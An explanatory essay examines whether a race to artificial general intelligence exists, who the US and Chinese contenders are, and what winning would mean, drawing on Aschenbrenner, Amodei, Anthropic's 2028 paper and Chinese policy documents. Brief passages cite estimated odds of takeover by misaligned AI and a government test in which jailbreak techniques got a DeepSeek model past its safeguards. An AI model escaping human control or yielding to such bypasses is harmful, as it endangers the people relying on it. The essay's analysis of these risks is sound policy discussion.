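# The race to artificial general intelligence: whether it is real, who is in it and what winning would mean

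## What is meant by a race to artificial general intelligence

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the contest, real or supposed, to be the first to build AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. The contenders people usually have in mind are a handful of American and Chinese companies and the two countries' governments. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, asked companies and governments to slow AI development, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. President Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

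In his answer, Trump assumes that there is a race and that winning it means one definite thing, neither of which is obvious. People who fully agree on who has built what can still disagree about who is winning, because they define winning differently.

### Four terms

AGI has no agreed definition. Roughly, a single AGI system could keep a company's books, draft its contracts and repair its software, each about as well as the people who do those jobs now. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose testing for it with the sets of cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) sets a far higher standard, under which AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Mark Gubrud's early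 definition, from 1997, is one of many collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). It covers systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the definitions of AGI given by Hendrycks and by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who describes it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. One complaint is that human cognition is a poor model of generality. Another, which matters more for a race, is that a definition nobody can measure hardly counts as one. A company could announce AGI and be right by Hendrycks's definition while still being far from AGI as the Commission defines it.

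Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. It would outperform people in science, engineering, strategy and persuasion by the sort of margin that chess programs already have over the best human players. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). The publisher's summary compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

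AGI might lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. Suppose an AI takes over the work of a laboratory's research staff and needs twelve months to produce a better successor, which needs six months to produce the next, which needs three. If the halving continued forever, the whole series would take no more than two years. It might not continue, because experiments take time and making chips requires factories. But even a few such steps could turn a lead of some months into a large gap in ability.

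The last term, decisive strategic advantage, is also Bostrom's, and it means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. An army with modern tanks and aircraft would have had such an advantage in the year 1000 but would not have it today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the dominant party may have to be safe from attack itself.

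Real cases are harder to agree on. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant proposed the American atomic monopoly after 1945, arguing that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and then dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that the destruction of a few more cities would probably not have defeated it. This disagreement suggests that the standard is demanding, since even a nuclear monopoly might not meet it.

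The most dramatic argument for racing combines these terms. It holds that whoever reaches AGI first will also be first to get the intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then an advantage that nobody can overturn. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that, strictly speaking, the target in this argument is any AI powerful enough to confer a decisive strategic advantage, even if it isn't general.

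### When a contest is a race

A rivalry is a race only if the rivals want the same thing, the prize depends on the order in which they arrive, and slowing down leaves them worse off. Two umbrella shops on one street compete, but they are not in a race. They want the same customers, and each loses money by closing for a week, but the shop that opened first does not get the whole market.

A race requires a defined goal that the rivals share. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that countries compete over economic output all the time but are not in a GDP race, because no country ever finishes. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* argues that AI lacks a clear goal too. Anyone can understand "build a bomb before Hitler" or "put a man on the moon", but, it argues, no two companies or experts mean the same thing by an AI that is smarter than people. Rivals may also have clear goals that differ.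 In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research institute, asks whether the United States is running toward the wrong finish line while China, more interested in putting AI into factories, runs toward a different one. If so, asking which of them is ahead may not mean much.

The most important condition is that the order of arrival matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the AGI race mathematically, assumes a substantial prize for the winner alone, little for anyone who comes later, and a risk of catastrophe that everyone shares. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists ways this could be wrong. Several contenders might arrive at nearly the same time, or nobody might be able to keep the technology to themselves, because spies steal it, other laboratories discover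 it independently, or it spreads in other ways. Froman asks what could happen in a gap of perhaps six months to put the first country in a categorically different position from the second. One answer is an intelligence explosion, and people who do not expect that mostly have no other answer.

How much it matters to be first depends on circumstances, as the atomic bomb shows. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that being first mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would surely have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union got the bomb first. It is much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made such a difference in the Cold War. For Roggeveen, the importance of being first in AI therefore depends on whether AI will be a weapon that eclipses nuclear arms, and whether the United States and China are in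 a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage. Agreements can also change how much being first matters. *Strategic Preemption* considers windfall clauses, which are promises by the winner to share the gains, and finds that if the share were large enough, the contest would no longer be winner-takes-all.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said during the September dispute that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). That follows only if the rival is close behind and keeps going. A leader that is far enough ahead can slow down somewhat without losing its place, and two rivals that slow down together can both keep theirs. Moving fast also carries risks. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told the company heads that they faced huge legal liability if their products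 enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks meant this as a jab at their motives, but if he is right about the liability, caution has financial value to a company, which therefore loses less by slowing down than it seems to.

A race can be a situation that contenders are in, but racing can also mean a way of behaving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this second sense when they define an actor as racing to AGI if its decisions about AI development are driven mainly by the goal of getting there faster than others. On that definition, a country can race against a rival that isn't racing. It can also race for a prize that does not exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that mere worry about a winner's decisive advantage could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage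 and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts perception versus reality among the dilemmas of the contest. Evidence that the prize is imaginary would therefore be a reason for actors to stop racing, but it would not show that nobody is racing.

### What the winner would have won

Winning the race can mean at least five things. The simplest is reaching AGI first, which is what the Commission wanted the United States to do. People who expect an intelligence explosion often care more about automating AI research first. That could happen before AGI, since a system might design excellent AI models and still be unable to do a lawyer's job.

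In a third sense, the race is for lasting dominance over rivals. Trump's foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A race in this sense has no set end, because a rival could still overtake the leader.

Others define victory by how widely AI is used. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told an Axios event that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world". OpenAI sells such infrastructure. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by Roggeveen, doubts that anyone will get a decisive strategic advantage and prefers to talk of winning "the AI future", which includes spreading good models through society as well as building them.

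Finally, some people would call it a win if the world came through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever built it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that a catastrophe from badly controlled AI would harm everyone, including whoever had won the race by rushing.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Alder and Birch are companies in one country, and Cedar is a company in another. In January, Birch builds a system that does all the work of its own research staff but little else. In March, Alder releases a system that matches a well-educated adult in every area. Cedar matches Alder in September and publishes its model for anyone to download. Three years later, the three companies are equally capable, most of the world's factories and clinics run on Cedar's models, and no system has escaped human control or caused a disaster.

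Alder reached AGI first, Birch automated AI research first, and Cedar's AI is the most widely used. Nobody has lasting dominance. If winning means a safe outcome, everybody won, including countries that built nothing. Alder's claim to have reached AGI first is also open to challenge, because a system on a par with a well-educated adult falls well short of the Commission's definition. By that definition, there may be no winner yet. More facts about the case would not settle who won, because the answer depends on what the race was meant to achieve.

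### Companies and states

The case also contains two contests, one between countries and one between companies. Alder's government can celebrate in March because one of its companies got there first, but Birch's shareholders, who live in the same country, have much less reason to. Amodei, Altman and Musk likewise all run American companies, so if one of them reaches AGI first, the United States has won in Trump's sense, but the other two have lost.

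Companies in the race want customers, revenue and investment, while governments want economic and military strength and a say over the standards that others adopt. A company probably could not turn a technical lead into power over states. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in KatjaGrace's reading group, thought governments were much more likely to confiscate the assets of an economically dominant firm than the firm was to start seizing the world's resources. A decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense may therefore be available only to states, or to a company with a state's permission, unless capability jumped too fast for any government to react.

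A race between companies and a race between countries would also have to be stopped in different ways. A government can bind all its own companies at once, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival by obeying, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. Amodei accordingly proposed common standards among democracies and negotiations with China, because one company acting alone would not be enough, The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sacks replied as if only companies were racing, and told the company heads to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

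People easily shift between talking about a race between companies and a race between countries, sometimes to their own advantage. Axios reported in 2025 that the talk of beating China was coming largely from inside the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for instance, argued for limits on chip exports to China by describing the Chinese company DeepSeek as beholden to an authoritarian government. His argument may well be right as a matter of national security, but DeepSeek is also Anthropic's competitor.

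### Three documents, 2017 to 2025

Official statements about the race between states have set different goals. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition and set out to build a Chinese "first-mover advantage" in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017, translated by DigiChina). China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council also admitted that China lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips. Although the plan's language is competitive, its targets concern research, industry and applications across the economy and do not include AGI.

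On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AGI an explicit goal. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission recommended that Congress authorise the government to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give AI supplies national priority. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

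The White House published its own plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025, eight months after the Commission asked for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It likens the contest to the space race, which it says America won, and asserts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. Much of it is about data centres, electricity, exports of American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from adversaries. It names slow adoption, particularly in large established organisations, as the bottleneck to getting the full benefit of AI.

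## The case for getting there first

The White House plan of 2025 takes it for granted that America should lead in AI. People who argue the point at length usually have AGI or superintelligence in mind, and their argument has five steps:

1. AGI is a few years away at most, and superintelligence may come soon after it.
2. Whoever has it well before everyone else will have overwhelming economic and military power.
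3. Somebody will build it, whatever any one company or country decides to do.
4. An authoritarian state with that power would be worse for the world than a democracy with it.
5. So democracies must get there first and stay ahead.

The best-known early statement of this argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, published in June 2024 as part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI much smarter than people, until the company fired him that April. Amodei and Anthropic have since made the argument in more detail, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the American relationship with China on AI, has made it more briefly. Some of these advocates gain if others accept it. Anthropic sells frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund, which manages more than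 $1.5 billion according to Aalborg University's notes for a course that assigns the essay.

### How soon, and how much power

Aschenbrenner expected AGI in about 2027. That forecast was bold when he made it, and Kannegieter (2024) complained two months later that its assumptions needed more scrutiny, but it looks less bold now. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was probably a year or two off if scaling laws held. These laws describe the observed pattern of models improving as developers use more computing power, and Amodei points out that more than a decade of evidence supports them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the developers of the Firefox browser used the company's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Trends can stop, and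 models may become skilled at software before they are as skilled at everything else. Still, of the five steps, this one is supported by the most measurement.

The claim about power relies much more on analogy. Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of twenty to thirty years in military technology. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because superintelligent researchers might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

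At ten times the usual pace, a two-year lead is equivalent to twenty years of ordinary progress, which is roughly the Gulf War gap. But a three-month lead is equivalent to only two and a half years, and an army with equipment that much older than its enemy's is far from helpless. Aschenbrenner argues that even a short lead could be decisive, because in a fast enough intelligence explosion a few months could separate human-level AI from something far beyond it, and superhuman hacking alone might then shut down a rival's forces. This argument is separate from the Gulf War comparison and depends on the explosion happening.

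Amodei compares a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He suggests that a country with a hundred million AI geniuses could, for example, put ten million on weapons research and another ten million on making drones. This would plausibly matter a great deal, but nobody has yet seen a lead in AI turn into a military victory, so how long a lead would have to be is a matter of judgement. Even Amodei and Aschenbrenner differ on whether a lead would overcome nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner disable an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them, while Amodei says only that he isn't sure the deterrent would hold.

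### Whether somebody else would build it, and who

In January 2026 Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. He added that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Bessent made a similar argument, quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, when he said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

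The point about companies is well supported, because several of them are already close together. The point about China is a prediction of how its government would respond to a pause, which nobody has tried. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, so he was advising Americans to plan for a full Chinese effort rather than reporting that one existed. *Against Aschenbrenner* also objects that his story is performative, meaning that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

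The preference for democracies starts from the fact that dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse to obey. Aschenbrenner describes a ruler with an obedient robot army, AI systems that check every citizen for dissent, and no reason to fear a coup. Anthropic cites current evidence from Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. The rest of the scenario is extrapolation, but it is not far-fetched.

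Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, and he wants democracies to hold the power because they can notice and correct their mistakes. American politicians tend to be blunter. Senator Jim Banks has called the contest "a moral race", and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero and China the supervillain, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those he fears might seize power with AI, democracies that are competitive in AI second, and AI companies, including his own, further down. For him, the fourth step is therefore a comparison of several dangerous owners, and he wants limits on what democratic governments may do with AI at home.

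### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner accepts that a close race would make developers careless, and treats that as a reason to get far ahead. During an intelligence explosion, he argues, developers may have to delay for perhaps six months to make sure they can control what they are building, or move a large share of their computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research, the work of making it pursue what people intend. A developer with a large lead can, in his phrase, "cash in" part of it to do this.

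A leader that is 24 months ahead can delay for six months and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same delay would put it four months behind, and if it fears what its rival will do with superintelligence, it probably won't delay at all. Aschenbrenner says a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

Amodei has the same idea and calls the lead a "buffer" that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. He wants to gain that lead mainly by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Unlike building AI faster, this widens the gap without making anyone in the democracies hurry. He thinks it could work for a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips.

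In April 2026 Bessent estimated the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. By that estimate, the six-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example would have used up the entire lead.

Another problem is that the United States may be a year ahead of China while its best company is only weeks ahead of the next American one. Even with that national lead, the company would have very little time to be careful unless common rules made its domestic rivals slow down too, as Amodei wants.

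### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's paper of 14 May 2026 is the fullest recent attempt to explain how a large lead might arise. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year.

In its preferred scenario, Washington has tightened its controls and the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. When an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing like it until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and the United States has the leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance. In the scenario it warns against, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces, its hackers get further into foreign infrastructure, and cheap Chinese models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer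 countries.

Anthropic estimated in the same paper that American systems were at least several months ahead. The outcome it fears is therefore roughly today's gap, but at a time when the technology is far more powerful and China has been quicker to adopt it. Anthropic also warns in its introduction of Chinese companies overtaking America, but the detailed scenario doesn't include that.

Anthropic bases its argument for the large lead on compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total processing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington had already tightened its restrictions. Neither comparison measures the actual gap between the two countries' laboratories. The Huawei comparison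 also leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or use in foreign data centres, and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

Anthropic then argues that the benefits of compute compound, because more compute allows more experiments, experiments lead to better algorithms, and better AI helps to design the next generation. Yet Chinese laboratories have stayed close with far less compute. Anthropic acknowledges their talent but attributes their progress mainly to evasion of the chip controls and to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. If that is right, stopping both would widen the gap, but the effect would be smaller if Chinese researchers' own skill matters more than Anthropic thinks. Anthropic says only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", and gives no calculation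 for it.

It asks Washington to do three things:

- Close the routes by which Chinese companies get advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, including smuggling and the use of data centres abroad.
- Deter distillation, for instance by making clear in law that it is illegal and by letting American companies share information about it.
- Promote exports of American AI.

Like the chip limits Amodei argued for earlier, all three would also help Anthropic's business by depriving its Chinese competitors of compute, protecting its models from imitation and helping it find foreign customers. That is a reason to want the 12-to-24-month figure from a source with less to gain.

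Aschenbrenner wanted the government to secure the laboratories first. In 2024 he thought China could probably make enough adequate chips and would be better than America at building power plants. He worried most about theft, because a rival that copied the key algorithms or the finished model would no longer be behind. Securing the laboratories is compatible with chip controls, but the controls would do much less good if he is right about theft.

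### The Trump administration's version

Bessent has put the stakes most strongly, telling an audience in Washington on 8 September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He added that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", including the large American defence budget. His remarks seemed aimed partly at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. He did not explain how a Chinese lead would make the rest of America's military power useless, so readers who want the reasoning have to go back to Aschenbrenner or Amodei.

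The administration mostly leaves out alignment. Only one of the fifteen items under the first heading of the White House plan is about understanding how AI systems work, controlling them and making them robust. In September Trump called worries about AI taking over "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president, as The Straits Times reported. An executive order of June 2026 lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

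The administration does take some dangers seriously, though. That same June it banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their protections against hacking. In November Bessent described a planned dialogue with China on superintelligence, in which the two countries would exchange methods for testing models before release and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. But Trump, who had agreed to the channel in September, was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants a lead so that the United States has room to be careful.

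They agree more about bargaining. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, quotes Bessent crediting the American lead for Beijing's interest in discussing guardrails. Anthropic argued in its paper, published the same day, that safety talks go best when the United States is far ahead. A month earlier, Bessent had estimated the lead at three to six months, so on his account even a short lead was enough to start talks. Getting China to accept real limits might take a longer lead, but the talks so far are no evidence of that.

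The administration and Anthropic also differ over open models. Bessent wants more of them, partly to stop large laboratories from shaping regulation to suit themselves, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Anthropic warns that when a model is open-weight, meaning its trained parameters are public, anyone can remove its safeguards. Chinese laboratories can also download such a model, so an American company that publishes its best work gives up part of the lead.

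Amodei rejects the argument that selling chips to China helps America win by spreading its "tech stack". He compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Bessent also told Congress that keeping advanced chips from other countries was very important, so Amodei disagrees with only some of those who want America to win.

### What the winner does next

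In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what the United States would do with its lead if it got AGI a year, or at most two, before China. In this scenario, every government now knows that AGI is possible and knows a good deal about how to build it. China's leaders declare an emergency and start their own crash programme.

A country that reached AGI before China could hack the Chinese projects or ask the United Nations to approve air strikes on them. It could also share the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Gwern argues that people who want to race rarely say which of these they favour, and that the options they would accept mostly don't preserve the advantage. Asking the AGIs for ideas isn't a plan either, since they may recommend something that people have already refused to do. Gwern thinks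 the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked what to do with their lead once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects. They built the bomb anyway, and the Soviet Union predictably wanted one too.

One reply to Gwern's scenario is that China never draws level. Amodei worries that an intelligence explosion could give the leader a "runaway advantage", and Bessent said of Mythos that a jump of that kind is "very difficult to catch up" with. The months-long gap that Anthropic reported in May is not yet a runaway advantage, though AI was only beginning to do its own research at that point.

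Aschenbrenner has a more specific plan. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it offers not to interfere in the affairs of China and other countries, and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them, if they accept safety rules and do not build dangerous systems. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up the bomb. This answers Gwern's question, but the plan must first get through a period when China can see that it is losing and can still do something about it. Aschenbrenner admits that the temptation to strike first would be great.

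Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that shares chips, economic benefits and defence among its members and denies the chips to its adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would. But members must reject AI-powered repression, so China's present government could join only by changing how it rules. In January Amodei had also written that democracies should help their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that language like this encourages authoritarian governments to race harder and makes deals with them less likely. It also weakens Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference, because a government that expects the winner to work for its downfall has little reason to trust such a promise.

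Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* sets out a plan for Magma, an imaginary AI company that is careful about safety. Magma should first scale up its AI aggressively while preparing its security and getting ready to have AI do safety research. Once AI has sped up AI development substantially, Magma might aim to automate further progress safely, to bring about a long coordinated pause, or to destroy itself. The plan does list possible endings, but it leaves the choice among them until late, when Magma will have the least time to think.

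### How much safety a short lead buys

Greenblatt's other objection concerns the plan of using the lead for safety work. He puts the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, and at perhaps 20% even if things went well for Anthropic and it was three months ahead of everyone else. He thinks a lead of two or three years, used well on safety, would make the risk substantially lower, but he doesn't expect anyone to have that long.

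These are one researcher's judgements, not the output of a model. The difference between 40% and 20% also doesn't measure the value of three months alone, because the second world is luckier for Anthropic in general. The objection does show how much depends on the size of the lead. Greenblatt and Aschenbrenner agree that two years would help a lot. They also agree that a short lead leaves the world in serious danger, and the lead in 2026 was short.

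A country with a short lead might make up for it with extra compute. If America really had 11 times as much compute as China, it could in principle match what China uses on capabilities and put the other ten elevenths into safety. Greenblatt thinks something like this could allow a moderate slowdown. But progress may be extremely fast by the time it matters most. If AI systems doing their own research would go from roughly human level to far beyond it in two months, slowing them fivefold would give people ten months, which is not long to solve a problem they have worked on for years. The compute also belongs to several competing companies with customers to serve, so somebody would have to make them all divert it to safety.

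The best reply is that fast AI would speed up safety research as well. Thousands of AI researchers could do many years of human work in three months, which is also why Aschenbrenner expects a short lead to produce decades' worth of weapons development. Greenblatt regards this as the main hope of the companies that take the problem seriously. But it requires people to rely on the AI's safety research before they know whether the AI can be trusted.

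Anthropic can also answer that the alternative to a careful leader may be a careless one. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. This is evidence of a difference in practice, but it mostly concerns whether people can misuse today's models. A company can train its models to refuse malicious requests without knowing how to control a superintelligence.

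## The case that China is not racing to AGI

Much of the argument for reaching AGI first assumes that China is trying to reach it too. In a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the picture of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes this line.

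The case that China is not racing to AGI combines the claim that Americans spread the story of a race because it is useful to them with the claim that China's leaders want something else from AI. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a story can be useful to the people who spread it and still be true.

### Who told the story, and what they wanted

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper tracing how technology companies have used the idea of a race to press for export controls, lighter regulation and work with the military. Lu describes the main episodes in a companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

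The claim that China is racing to AGI began in 2017, after China's State Council announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Senators were considering new rules for companies like Facebook. Zuckerberg warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese companies and said that American companies would fall behind if their work on technologies like facial recognition was restricted. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government, and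 had gone for a well-publicized jog around Tiananmen Square.

Scale AI prepares training data for AI models and sells to the Pentagon. It won a $249 million defense contract in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the company took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan for doing so. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, had already told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI.

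Others used the story to argue against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the White House's 2025 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. The company cited the need to beat China as a reason for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. According to an essay in Lawfare, lobbyists also told Congress that a patchwork of state AI laws would slow America in its race with China.

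This is good evidence that companies have found the story useful, but much weaker evidence that it got them what they wanted. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the armed forces had their own reasons to want AI. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, though his stated objection was that the bill judged models by their size rather than by how people used them. Congress rejected the moratorium on state AI laws despite the warnings about China.

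The companies also disagree about what beating China requires. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. They don't seem to be running a single campaign with a shared aim. Some people who described a race with China also had no obvious commercial interest in doing so. Lu cites an Axios report that Biden's senior officials said in private that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. These officials seem to have believed there was a race, though they may have been wrong.

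*Transformer* has interests in this debate, which Lu discloses. Its main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the think tanks that Lu credits with shaping the Biden administration's views. Hashim, who co-wrote the paper, edits *Transformer*. Ó hÉigeartaigh has been warning about race rhetoric since at least 2018, when he and Cave assessed the danger that it would encourage people to cut corners on safety, in *An AI race for strategic advantage*. None of this refutes the argument, just as Zuckerberg's motives don't refute his.

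### What the Chinese government says it wants

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke made the case directly in a 2025 essay in The Wire China. They argue that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon, because the advisers think today's methods are a promising step toward it but probably not enough. The country's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and they mainly want AI to bring economic growth that depends less on cheap exports.

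That April, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, published *An anon asks the question*, a debate between two invented characters. The Believer thinks China is racing to AGI, and the Skeptic doesn't. A surprising amount of the debate depends on the meaning of the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI in the American sense but can also mean "general-purpose AI", a program that does several jobs instead of one.

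When the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for the development of "general artificial intelligence" in the spring of 2023, it probably meant general-purpose AI rather than AGI. The timing is some evidence that it meant AGI, because ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and AGI was being widely discussed. But an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* soon explained the phrase by contrasting general-purpose with specialized AI. The industry ministry then invited projects under the same heading, which it listed alongside the metaverse. The data centres it had in mind would contain 1,024 chips each, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

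The government's main AI policy of 2025, the "AI+" initiative, aims to get AI used throughout the economy. According to Lu and the newsletter High Capacity, it does not mention AGI. Yet the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, concluded from the same policy that AGI was "now written into China's operating system for modernization". It reasoned that the government had tied the most advanced models to industrial goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035, and had set ministries, laboratories and companies to work on them together.

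Jamestown and Lu disagree about what counts as pursuing AGI. Jamestown is right that a government planning to fill its factories with AI needs strong models and can't be indifferent to the frontier. But China could carry out those plans on schedule without caring which country first built a system that matched humans at everything, so Lu's reading is more useful for judging whether China is racing.

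The official language changed in March 2026. The new Five-Year Plan calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". It uses the old phrase, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, but discusses general-purpose models under a different term. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab concludes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that nobody can now safely assume the phrase just means general-purpose AI. Qian describes the government as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI will arrive within years and change everything. "Explore" is mild language from a state that is good at setting targets, and AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary.

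Xi Jinping's remarks also support both views. In January 2026 he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and urged a "whole-of-nation" effort to develop China's own technology. He also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, which had already left data centres with idle computing power, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. A leader who thought superintelligence was two years away and would decide who ruled the world would probably worry less about idle capacity.

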